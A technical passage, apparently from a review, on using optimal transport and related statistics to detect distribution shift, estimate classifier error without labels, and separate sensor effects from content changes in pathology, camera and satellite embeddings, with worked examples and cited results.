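Another option is to use transport only while training the classifier, so that its ordinary confidence becomes a better warning. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, use it to create artificial OOD images:

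1. Train an encoder and a decoder, so that images can be turned into embeddings and back.
2. Find the cheapest way to move a smooth cloud of random noise onto the embeddings of the training images. This divides the noise into regions, one for each training image.
3. Look at the boundaries between neighbouring regions, where a tiny step in the noise changes the destination abruptly. Keep the boundaries where the two destinations point in the most different directions.
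4. Mix the two embeddings on either side of such a boundary, and decode the mixture into an image.
5. Train the classifier on equal numbers of real and artificial images, and teach it to give every class the same probability on the artificial ones.

The artificial images tend to combine features of different classes. Unlike WOOD, the method doesn't require collecting OOD examples. At test time, the classifier can evaluate a single input.

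For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on house numbers fell from 84% to 13%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. On CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, it fell only from 86% to 65%. With a rival method that trains on a collection of real outliers, average confidence was 56% on house numbers and 81% on CIFAR-100.

The improvement comes with higher test error, contrary to the paper's claim that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. Error rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100. The method can also make a classifier more confident on out-of-distribution inputs, as when the CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 images rose from 56% to 62%.

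An alarm's detection rate depends on how much the confidence values for normal and out-of-distribution images overlap, which average confidence doesn't show. Confidence on normal images also fell slightly.

### When OOD inputs can be identified

Some OOD inputs are beyond any detector, with or without transport. Let P be the distribution of normal embeddings and Q the distribution of OOD ones. For any rule that looks at one embedding at a time,

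detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. If TV is 0.3, no rule with a 5% false alarm rate can catch more than 35% of OOD inputs. Near-perfect detection requires P and Q to have almost no overlap, and an encoder can only increase the overlap that exists in the raw inputs.

Even when P and Q do not overlap, detection requires some information about where Q lies. The best rule flags embeddings that are much more likely under Q than under P, but an operator usually has no sample from Q. Every method therefore makes some assumption about Q. WOOD learns from examples of OOD inputs, NegLabel uses unrelated words, and Tang and colleagues use artificial images, assuming that OOD inputs look like mixtures of classes. A nearest-neighbour score assumes that OOD inputs lie far from normal ones.

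An unlabelled batch provides real information about Q, which is the best argument for the batch methods. Suppose a share π of the batch is OOD and the rest follows P. The batch then has the distribution

M = (1 − π)P + πQ,

and the probability that an input x is OOD is 1 − (1 − π)P(x)/M(x). A classifier trained to separate the reference sample from the batch can estimate the ratio P(x)/M(x). Ranking inputs by that ratio puts those most likely to be OOD first, and doesn't require knowing π.

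But the batch alone doesn't determine π. Suppose normal inputs fall equally in regions A and B, and the batch has 40% in A, 40% in B and 20% in a new region C. This batch could be 20% OOD, with all the OOD inputs in C, or 40% OOD, with half of them in C and a quarter each in A and B. To decide between these explanations, we would have to assume that some kinds of normal input never occur among the OOD ones.

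The formula also assumes that the normal part of the batch still follows P, which is false when the mix of classes changes, but the ranking can still be correct. For example, with nine inputs at 0 and one at 5, the ratio P(x)/M(x) is about 0.56 at 0 and zero at 5, so the OOD input still ranks first, whereas column entropy ranks it last. A classifier trained on the two samples would therefore be a natural alternative to the batch transport methods, but neither Feng and colleagues nor the OT-DETECTOR paper includes one.

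## Whether a larger distance means a less accurate model

The distance between the reference and current samples can rise enough to set off an alarm without the model making more mistakes. The slanted sixes in MNIST, for example, were a real shift that didn't make the model less accurate. Under certain assumptions, W1 limits how much worse the model can have become, but those assumptions often fail. The best estimates of accuracy come from transporting the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

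### An upper limit from W1

Let ℓ(z) be the model's expected loss at embedding z, meaning its average loss over all inputs with that embedding. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, ℓ(z) is the error rate at z. The argument needs two assumptions:

- ℓ is the same function before and after the shift.
- ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance, so |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L · d(z, z′).

Dividing ℓ by L gives a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it is one of the witness functions permitted for W1. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the gap between its averages on the two samples can't exceed W1. Multiplying by L again gives

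|mean loss on current data − mean loss on reference data| ≤ L · W1.

If L = 0.05 and W1 = 2, the mean loss changes by at most 0.10. A model with a 5% error rate before the shift would therefore have an error rate of at most 15% after it.

This is only an upper limit, so the loss could also stay the same, or fall because the inputs have moved to a region where the model does well. A small W1 is therefore reassuring if L is known, but a large W1 doesn't show that anything is wrong.

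In high dimensions, even a harmless batch can give a useless limit. Two samples from the same standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions are almost 39 apart, so the limit is 0.05 × 39, or about 1.9, but an error rate can't change by more than 1. Subtracting the typical distance between samples from the same distribution doesn't fix this. In the earlier example, a true W1 of 1 barely raised the sample distance, so the result would understate the shift and the limit would no longer hold.

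### Where the argument fails

Operators rarely know L. They can estimate it by comparing error rates in neighbouring regions of labelled reference data, but the shift may move inputs to regions with no reference data.

L can also be very large, because a classifier's answer changes abruptly at its decision boundary. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers and the model answers A below 0 and B above it, but 90% of the inputs near 0 on each side are really A. The error rate is then 10% just below 0 and 90% just above it. Moving every input from −0.01 to 0.01 gives a W1 of only 0.02 but raises the error rate by 80 percentage points, so L must be at least 0.8/0.02 = 40.

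The first assumption fails when the relation between embeddings and labels changes. When users started calling newsletters spam, the emails stayed the same, so W1 was zero. A filter that had made no mistakes would now be wrong about every newsletter, a third of all the emails in that example. *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025) proves in a lemma that W1 between two joint distributions of embeddings and labels is at most W1 between the embeddings plus the average W1 between the label distributions at each embedding. The second term accounts for the change that W1 between the embeddings misses, but calculating it requires labels from both periods.

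The encoder can cause the same failure even under covariate shift. Suppose two kinds of image have the same embedding, and the model is right about the first kind and wrong about the second. If the mix goes from 9:1 to 1:1, the error rate at that embedding rises from 10% to 50%, but W1 is still zero.

Large movements can also be harmless if they are in a direction that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and neither the classifier's predictions nor the labels depend on the second. A shift of (0, 10) has a W1 of 10 and changes no predictions, while a shift of (0.5, 0) has a W1 of only 0.5 but can push many inputs across the decision boundary.

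### Confidence Optimal Transport

One way to ignore irrelevant directions is to compare the model's outputs instead of its embeddings. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, do this with a method they call COT. It needs no labels for the current data, but it assumes that the proportions of the classes haven't changed:

1. Calibrate the classifier on labelled reference data, so that its average confidence matches its accuracy.
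2. Run it on the current inputs and record the class probabilities for each one.
3. Make a list of labels with the same class proportions as the reference data.
4. Find the cheapest plan for assigning the inputs to these labels, where assigning an input to class k costs 1 − pₖ, and pₖ is the probability the classifier gave to that class.
5. Use the average cost as the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose half the inputs should be A and half B. The classifier predicts A for eight of ten inputs and B for two, each with 90% confidence. Its average confidence suggests an error rate of 10%. But COT has to assign five inputs to each class, so it moves three of the eight to B. Each of those three adds 0.9 to the total and each of the other seven adds 0.1, so the estimate is (2.7 + 0.7)/10 = 34%. If the classes really are balanced, at least three of the ten predictions must be wrong, so the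 error rate can't be as low as 10%.

They tested COT on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with fog, blur and other corruptions added at five strengths. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points, for three kinds of network. Thresholded confidence estimates the error rate as the share of inputs whose confidence is below a cutoff, chosen so that this share equals the true error rate on reference data. Model disagreement is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks give different answers.

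| Images | Average confidence | Model disagreement | Thresholded confidence | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.0 | 33.6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to model disagreement, because both networks started from the same pretrained weights and so probably made similar mistakes. COT also needs more data than thresholded confidence does. Its estimates were best with at least ten images per class and deteriorated with only one or two. Lu and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 images in total.

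These corruptions left the class proportions unchanged, as COT assumes. When the proportions do change, COT can overestimate the error rate. Suppose the share of sick patients rises from 5% to 20%, and a classifier identifies every patient correctly with 100% confidence. COT has to move 15% of the patients from "sick" to "healthy", so it estimates an error rate of 15% when the true rate is zero.

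COT's transport costs are probabilities of being wrong, so their average is already in the units of an error rate. A distance between embeddings has no such link to mistakes, so COT's success doesn't show that W1 between embeddings predicts accuracy.

### Average confidence as a Wasserstein distance

Average confidence is also a transport estimate, although computing it requires no transport solver. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that 1 minus the average confidence equals the Wasserstein distance from the classifier's probabilities to its own predicted labels. Each input is matched to its most probable class, which is the closest label, so no other set of labels can give a smaller distance. COT's error estimate is therefore always at least as high as the one from average confidence.

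This explains why average confidence can be far too optimistic. If the classifier starts to favour one class, the labels its predictions are compared with shift in the same way. The distance between the predicted and true class proportions is a lower limit on the error rate, and was 30% in the example with ten inputs. When the assumed class proportions are correct, COT's estimate of the error rate, unlike one based on average confidence, is guaranteed to be at least half that limit, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

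The same paper tests COT on eleven image and text datasets, including natural shifts such as differently stained tissue samples. It introduces a thresholded version, which counts how many inputs have a transport cost above a cutoff instead of averaging the costs. Counting limits the effect of a few very large costs, and the thresholded version gave the most accurate estimates for most models and datasets.

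### Radar in changing seas

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the result about average confidence again and apply the same approach to radar. Their main estimator, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), uses the same formula as COT. They also test a thresholded version, TPOT.

Zang and colleagues used 71 hourly recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made in seas ranging from fairly calm to rough. Reflections from waves can hide a ship or a buoy, and their statistics change with the weather. They trained each of eight detectors on a different recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70, which gave 560 estimates.

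The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. The two-class task was to decide whether a target was present, and the five-class task also required identifying which of four targets it was.

| Estimator | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

To calculate these averages, they grouped the results by true error rate and weighted every group equally, so rare, severe failures count as much as common, mild ones. This makes sense for a safety monitor, but it also penalizes average confidence more heavily, because that method did worst when the detector made many mistakes.

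The results are impressive for real, changing data, but the setting suits the method. All the recordings came from one radar covering the same area for less than three days, and two of the four targets were fixed buoys, so stable class proportions are more plausible there than in a hospital or a busy port.

POT's error estimate can be wrong even when class proportions are stable. If half the inputs are A and half are B, and the classifier swaps every label with 99% confidence, POT estimates an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 100%. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such swaps.

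### Detectors of AI-written text

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested directly whether a larger distance between embeddings goes with a larger fall in text detectors' performance. They trained five neural networks on a collection called HC3 to tell human answers from ChatGPT's, then tested the networks on answers from five other language models.

For each language model, they measured the W2 distance between its text and ChatGPT's, using embeddings from the DeBERTa network reduced to 64 principal components. They treated both sets of embeddings as normally distributed. They then calculated the rank correlation between this distance and the fall in each detector's AUC, separately for questions from HC3 and from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions.

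| Distance | HC3 | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | −0.369 (p = 0.070) | −0.322 (p = 0.117) |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −0.298 (p = 0.148) | −0.443 (p = 0.027) |

Both correlations for W2 are negative, so text from more distant language models tended to lower AUC less, but neither is significant at the 5% level. For example, text from TinyLlama was at a distance of 0.93 from ChatGPT's and lowered one detector's AUC by 0.006, while text from a small Qwen model was at a distance of 0.68 and lowered it by 0.050.

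A negative correlation can arise because the distance does not depend on where human text lies. Suppose human text has an embedding of 0, ChatGPT's text has an embedding of 10, and the detector classifies anything below 5 as human. If a new model's text is at 20, it is 10 away from ChatGPT's text, but the detector still classifies it correctly. If the new model's text is at 4, it is only 6 away, but the detector classifies it as human.

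The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each correlation covers 25 pairs of detectors and language models, but all five detectors share the same distance for each language model, so there are only five different distances. With five independent points, only a perfect ranking would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The study can't rule out a relationship between distance and performance, but it gives clear counterexamples to the idea that a larger distance always means a larger fall in performance.

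The relationship can also vary within one application. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) measured how a malware classifier's learned rules changed over time. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for one malware family and −0.85 for another. They did not test Wasserstein distances against accuracy.

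By contrast, *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) finds that smaller Wasserstein distances correlate with higher test accuracy in large vision and language models. But those distances are between two random subsets of the same dataset, and the correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes when its data shift.

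### Kernel and classifier statistics

MMD gives a similar upper limit. If ℓ belongs to the kernel's function class and has norm at most B, the mean loss changes by at most B · MMD. Sample MMD doesn't have the large offset that makes the W1 limit useless in 768 dimensions. But B is as hard to know as L, and a function that jumps at a decision boundary doesn't belong to the Gaussian kernel's function class.

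Researchers have also used MMD and the Fréchet distance between embeddings to predict accuracy. Lu and colleagues point out that these distances aren't error rates, so converting them to error rates requires a regression fitted to labelled data from shifted distributions. Such regressions often do worse on kinds of shift they weren't fitted to. The same objection applies to W1 between embeddings.

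A bound based on total variation doesn't require an assumption about smoothness. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and ℓ stays the same, the mean loss changes by at most the total variation distance, so at a distance of 0.3 the error rate can rise by at most 30 percentage points. However, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart gives only a lower limit on total variation, so its failure to separate them doesn't guarantee that the model is still accurate.

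An operator with labeled reference examples can also weight them with a classifier, as Leong did, and use the weights to estimate the model's current error rate. Suppose 90% of reference inputs are easy, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 20% error rate. The overall rate is 3.8%. If half the current inputs are hard, the weighted estimate is 11%. Leest and colleagues note that this assumes the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. The method also needs reference examples that resemble the current inputs, which Leong lacked when his regression separated the two sets perfectly.

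Methods that involve the deployed model itself are more promising. Like Detectron, the method of Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed one on current inputs. Mishra and Liu start from an earlier limit by Rosenfeld and Garg and add a term, λ, for cases where the correct labelling rule differs between the two distributions:

current error ≤ reference error + (disagreement on current data − disagreement on reference data) + sampling allowance + λ

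λ is the combined error on both distributions of the single labelling rule that fits them best. Suppose the reference error is 5%, and the critic's predictions differ from the model's on 2% of reference inputs and 20% of current ones. If λ = 0, the limit is 23% plus the sampling allowance, which is about 6 percentage points for 2,000 inputs from each distribution at 95% confidence.

Calculating λ requires labels for current data, so Mishra and Liu follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming that one correct labelling rule applies to both distributions. This assumption makes λ zero and excludes concept shift. They also assume that the critic finds at least as much extra disagreement as the true labels would.

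Mishra and Liu improve how the critic handles inputs that could have come from either distribution. The original critic has to agree with the model on such inputs when they come from the reference sample and disagree when they come from the current one. They train a classifier to separate the two samples and use its probabilities to reduce the reward for disagreeing on current inputs that look like reference ones. They report that the limits become tighter and remain reliable. They also argue that earlier estimators, apparently including COT, have low average errors but often overestimate accuracy when the shift is large.

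*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries another way to correct for the deployed model's biases. It combines the model's predictions with those of a large, general-purpose model and measures how closely the deployed model's own predictions match the combined ones. This helps only if the general-purpose model doesn't make the same mistakes.

None of these studies compares W1, MMD and an ordinary classifier test on the same embeddings as predictors of lost accuracy, so there is no good reason to expect any one of them to predict it best. COT is a better choice if class proportions are stable, and the disagreement limit suits an operator who would rather overestimate the error rate than underestimate it.

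### Labels that would settle the question

Labelling a small random sample of a single batch gives a direct estimate of the model's accuracy on it, without computing a distance. If the true error rate is 15%, 200 labelled inputs estimate it with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a normal rate of 5%.

To find out whether a distance can replace labels in a particular deployment, an operator could run the following test:

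1. Collect at least 25 batches of the same size from different times, places and conditions, including batches with small distances.
2. Label 200 random inputs from each batch and calculate the model's error rate.
3. Calculate W1, MMD, the classifier's AUC, average confidence and COT on the same batches.
4. Fit the relation between each statistic and the error rate on some kinds of shift, such as new lighting and new seasons.
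5. Check the predictions on kinds of shift left out of step 4, such as a new site.

Batches with small distances are important to include because they can reveal harmful shifts that the distance doesn't detect. The batches should also be independent. With 25 independent batches, a correlation must be about 0.4 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level. The same number of batches from consecutive hours of one camera would provide much less evidence.

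This takes 5,000 labels, which may be too many for one deployment. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) uses labels from elsewhere. It pairs measures of shift with the true accuracy of several models on many labelled datasets, trains a predictor on those pairs, and adapts it with a new labelled dataset. An operator would still need some local labels to check that the predictor works.

If labels arrive late, as when a hospital takes months to confirm a diagnosis, the operator can save each batch's distances and predictions and compare distance with accuracy once the labels arrive. Retraining the model changes ℓ, so the operator has to check this relation again even if the encoder stays the same.

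## Sensors that share one encoder

A hospital that buys a second scanner usually feeds the new images to its existing encoder. The new scanner has its own optics, focus, colour processing and file compression, so the same glass slide produces different pixels and a different embedding. A microphone that picks up less treble likewise changes the embedding of every voice recording. Satellites that cover similar wavelengths can divide them into different bands. *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025) gives the example of Landsat-7, which has 8 bands, and Sentinel-2, which has 13.

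A distance between data from two devices mixes a sensor effect, caused by the devices, with a content change, caused by what they recorded.

### Separating the sensor from the content

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers. Sensor A gives 0 for a healthy patient and 10 for a sick one, and sensor B gives 2 more than A for the same patient. The reference sample comes from A, where 70% of patients are healthy, so 70% of its points are at 0 and 30% are at 10. The current sample comes from B, where half the patients are healthy, so half its points are at 2 and half are at 12.

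W1 between the two sensors' embeddings is 4. If B had recorded the same mix of patients as A, every point would have moved by 2, so W1 would be 2. If B had the new mix but no offset, the plan would move 20% of the mass from 0 to 10, and W1 would again be 2. So half of the distance comes from the sensor offset and half from the change in patient mix.

The two parts don't always add up this way. If B subtracted 2 instead of adding it, W1 would be 3.2. The parts can even cancel each other: if every patient's true value rose by 2 and the new sensor read 2 too low, W1 would be zero and the monitor would miss a real change.

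An obvious correction, making the two means equal, subtracts too much. The means are 3 and 7, so it subtracts 4 from every current reading, but the sensor caused only 2 of that difference. The other 2 came from the larger share of sick patients. The subtraction puts the points at −2 and 8 and gives a W1 of 3.2, which is wrong.

Paired readings separate the sensor offset from the content change. If both sensors record the same few patients, B reads 2 higher every time. Subtracting this offset puts the current points at 0 and 10, and W1 is then 2, which is the content change.

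In this example, someone could guess the offset without pairs because both clusters have visibly moved by 2, but only by assuming that the sensor does nothing else. If the clusters were spread out and overlapped, a sensor that stretched part of its scale could make a 70/30 mix look like a 50/50 one, and no one could rule that out from unlabelled embeddings alone.

### Hospitals and scanners

Much of the evidence on real encoders comes from pathology. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 small tissue images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image, they took the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score they discuss, 0.74.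 A logistic regression on its embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

Much of this hospital signature may come from how the laboratory cuts and stains the tissue. The images came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which digitized its slides centrally, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Differences between scanners may therefore have contributed little.

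A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 tissue classes from 34 centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. It also reports that standardizing the images' colours and then correcting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

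Researchers can isolate a scanner's effect by scanning the same slide on several devices. The SCORPION collection has 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five devices. In *SCORPION* (2025), a plot that ignores the pairing shows the scanners' point clouds overlapping so much that the scanners could seem interchangeable. A second plot shows how far each region moved from its own image on a reference scanner, and it makes the differences between scanners clear. An unpaired comparison can therefore understate a sensor effect as well as overstate it.

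In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) measured these movements with two encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath. Both encoders output 384 numbers per region, which Hou and Huang rescaled using the reference scanner's average and spread. Changing the scanner moved a region's embedding by 18.7 on average with Prost40M and 17.6 with DistillPath. Two unrelated regions from the reference scanner should be about √(2 × 384), or 27.7, apart, so changing the scanner moves an embedding about two-thirds as far as switching to unrelated tissue would.

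Despite this, the nearest of 80 reference images showed the same region 94% of the time with Prost40M and 99.8% of the time with DistillPath. This is probably because a scanner shifts many embeddings in similar directions, which leaves the differences between tissues largely intact. An encoder can therefore identify tissue well and still produce a large W1 between scanners.

### Cameras

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 general image encoders. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photograph to search for its twin from the other camera. Some encoders found the twin almost every time when the other photographs in the search came from the twin's type of camera. When the others came from the query's type of camera, one of these encoders succeeded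 less than 85% of the time, because photographs of the wrong object were closer to the query than the twin was.

The effect was strongest in encoders trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. In a separate set of Flickr photographs, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one version of CLIP came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for an encoder trained on labelled classes. People may photograph different things with phones, which could explain part of this. To reduce the influence of subject matter, Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each image in another test. Many CLIP-like encoders could still identify the camera's maker more than 25% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine makers.

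Changing the settings of one camera can also cause a shift. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of a screen showing ImageNet pictures, taken under different lighting and camera settings. Its successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting instead of two. Both collections use 27 combinations of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures, plus five automatic exposures. Their test sets contain 64,000 and 192,000 images respectively, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025).

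OOD detectors designed to detect new kinds of object did poorly on ImageNet-ES, but the benchmark measures detection and accuracy, not how far the embeddings moved. Its brightest camera setting also gives roughly 160,000 times the exposure of its darkest, so some photographs must be almost entirely black or white, and correcting their embeddings can't restore detail the camera didn't record.

### Satellites

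For *The View From Space* (2025), Demilt, LaHaye and Tenneson collected images of 600 places in Indiana from Landsat 8, Landsat 9, Sentinel-2 and HLS, a product that combines Landsat and Sentinel data. Their two encoders were Prithvi, which was trained only on HLS, and DOFA, which was trained on data from several kinds of sensor and adjusts its first layer to the wavelengths of its input.

Prithvi and DOFA embed the same place differently depending on which satellite photographed it. Only 16% of a place's ten nearest neighbours were the same for Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images with Prithvi, and 19% with DOFA. With either encoder, a simple classifier could also identify the source of a small image patch about 90% of the time, compared with at most about 25% by guessing.

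Sensor differences don't explain all of this. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 carry nearly identical instruments, yet their Prithvi embeddings shared only 18% of neighbours. Each image combines clear views from a two-month period, and the satellites pass on different days, so clouds and growing crops probably account for some of the mismatch. The classifier's task may also have been easy if patches from one image appeared in both its training and test sets.

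The encoders kept useful information from every source. Depending on the source, 56% to 60% of a patch's neighbours had the same main crop as the patch with Prithvi, and 69% to 72% did with DOFA.

### Mapping one sensor onto the other

There are two views on how to correct for a new sensor without paired readings. The first is that a transport plan can do it. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, treat a change such as sensor drift as an unknown transformation of the data and estimate it as follows:

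1. Find the plan that moves the labelled reference embeddings onto the unlabelled current ones at the lowest total squared distance.
2. Replace each reference embedding with the average of the current embeddings that receive its mass, weighted by how much each receives.
3. Train a classifier on the moved points, which keep their labels.

They prove that the plan matches every point correctly if each current point equals Ax + b for some reference point x, where A is a positive definite matrix and b is a fixed offset. Such a matrix only stretches or squeezes the data along perpendicular directions. Adding 2 to every reading is one such transformation. If sensor B had recorded the same patients as sensor A, the plan would send 0 to 2 and 10 to 12.

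A rotation doesn't qualify, and the method failed for large rotations in a simulation with two crescent-shaped classes. After a 40° rotation, a classifier without correction misclassified 31% of points. Transport with an added penalty for sending reference points of different classes to the same current point reduced this to 1.3%. After a 90° rotation, the error was 51% even with transport.

Another test used photographs of ten kinds of object from an online shop, a standard image collection, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The table gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on 4,096-dimensional embeddings. JDA is a rival method that aligns the two sets in a lower-dimensional space, using provisional labels for the new images.

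| Training → test images | No correction | JDA | Transport with class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 pairs | 65.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Webcam → SLR | 97.5% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| SLR → webcam | 85.7% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

Transport's average gain of 23 points is large, but its lead over JDA is small. The last two rows come closest to a change of camera alone. In those rows, transport raised accuracy in one direction and lowered it slightly in the other. With embeddings from the network's next layer, transport lowered webcam-to-SLR accuracy from 98.5% to 91.4%.

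Courty and colleagues chose each method's settings using labelled images from the new source. That treats the methods equally, but an operator who has no such labels may get worse results than those in the table.

### When class proportions change

The other view is that unpaired mapping erases real changes and mismatches the classes when their proportions differ. The example with two sensors supports both objections. Half of the current points are at 2, so only 50% of the reference mass can move there from 0. Another 20% of the reference mass, also from healthy patients at 0, has to go to the sick patients at 12.

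If the operator moves the mass exactly according to the plan, the distance afterwards is zero and no longer reflects the content change. Step 2 instead averages the destinations, which puts healthy patients at about 4.9 and sick ones at 12. W1 between these moved points and the current sample is 2.9, which is also wrong.

A classifier can tolerate this better than a monitor can. With healthy examples at 4.9 and sick ones at 12, a nearest-neighbour rule still classifies every reading from B correctly. This is consistent with the claim by Courty and colleagues that their method requires equal class proportions in principle but tolerates small differences in practice.

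Larger differences in class proportions are a problem for methods of this general kind. *RLSbench* (2023) tested 13 domain adaptation methods, which adapt a model to new data, on more than 500 pairs of image, text or table datasets. When class proportions changed, failures were more widespread than people had realized. Balancing the classes during training and then adjusting the classifier to the estimated new proportions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the change was large, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions stayed the same.

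ComBat, a simpler unpaired correction often used for data from several sites, adjusts the average and spread of each feature. When *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) applied it to embeddings of brain scans, differences between sites remained.

Transport researchers have responded by estimating the new proportions. Redko, Courty and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, estimate them together with the plan, using several labelled sources. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, show that good results on new data require aligning each class as well as the overall distributions, and they reweight the labelled data to match the estimated proportions. (Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation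 for domain adaptation*, take another route and match embeddings and predicted labels together.)

In the example, a simple version of reweighting chooses the weights on the points at 0 and 10 that minimize W1 to the current sample. The best weights are 50/50, and the plan then moves every point by 2, so reweighting recovers both the new mix and the offset. Unbalanced transport, which can leave the surplus 20% unmoved, would also find the offset with a suitable penalty.

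But this works only because the offset is small. If B added 6 instead of 2, healthy patients would be at 6 and sick ones at 16. Both values are closer to 10 than to 0, so W1 is smallest when the points at 10 get all the weight, which implies that every patient is sick. For this rule to work, the offset has to be less than 5, half the gap between the two classes.

A transport map is a reasonable way to keep a classifier working on a new sensor when class proportions are stable or can be estimated, but it is poorly suited to preparing data for a shift test because it minimizes the distance the test measures.

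### Separate references and matched subsets

The simplest alternative is to keep a reference sample for each sensor and compare new readings from B only with earlier readings from B. A constant sensor effect then appears in both samples and cancels out.

This also prevents alarms when only the proportion of images from each device changes. Suppose A and B record the same mix of patients and each supplies half of a pooled reference sample. If B supplies 80% of next week's images, 30% of the mass has moved from A's readings to B's. With an offset of 2 between the devices, W1 rises by 0.6 although the patient mix hasn't changed.

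Using a separate reference for each sensor leaves less data for each test, which reduces power, and five sensors require five tests. An operator can instead run one test that sums the distances for all the sensors and shuffles points only within each sensor. This keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level if the points within each sensor are exchangeable.

A new sensor has no earlier data, and any fault present on its first day becomes part of its reference sample. Until the sensor has collected enough normal data, the operator can compare matched subsets across sensors, such as images of the same tissue type or of the same fields in the same week. In the example, healthy patients differ by 2 between the sensors, and so do sick ones, so the operator can measure the sensor effect without scanning any patient on both machines. This assumes that B's sick patients are as sick as A's.

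Matching on the model's own predictions is risky. If B added 6 and the model classified anything above 5 as sick, it would classify all of B's patients as sick.

### Calibrating with paired readings

Paired readings avoid these assumptions about the mix of content, but they have to be numerous and varied enough. If the difference between two readings of the same object has a standard deviation of 5, 100 pairs estimate an average offset of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. Pairs from only healthy patients don't show whether the same offset applies to sick ones.

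Real scanners do more than add a constant. The table gives the average distance that remained, in Hou and Huang's experiments, between the same region on a reference scanner and on another one. The training pairs included the other scanner for the columns marked "known" but not for those marked "new".

| Correction | Prost40M, known | Prost40M, new | DistillPath, known | DistillPath, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
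| None | 18.7 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Subtract the average offset | 11.3 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Linear map plus an offset | 9.6 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Map using the rest of the slide | 11.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

Subtracting a known scanner's average offset removed 39% of the distance with Prost40M and 21% with DistillPath. For a new scanner, only the average offset over the other scanners was available, and subtracting it removed 15% and 10%, respectively. Collecting pairs for each device is therefore worthwhile.

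The last row is Hou and Huang's own method. It compares the other nine regions of a slide with similar regions from the reference scanner, then uses a map learned from paired scans to predict how far the scanner has shifted the region of interest. The slide being corrected therefore needs only one scan. Most of the benefit remained when they took the nine regions from a different slide on the same scanner, which suggests that most of the correctable shift comes from the scanner rather than the individual slide.

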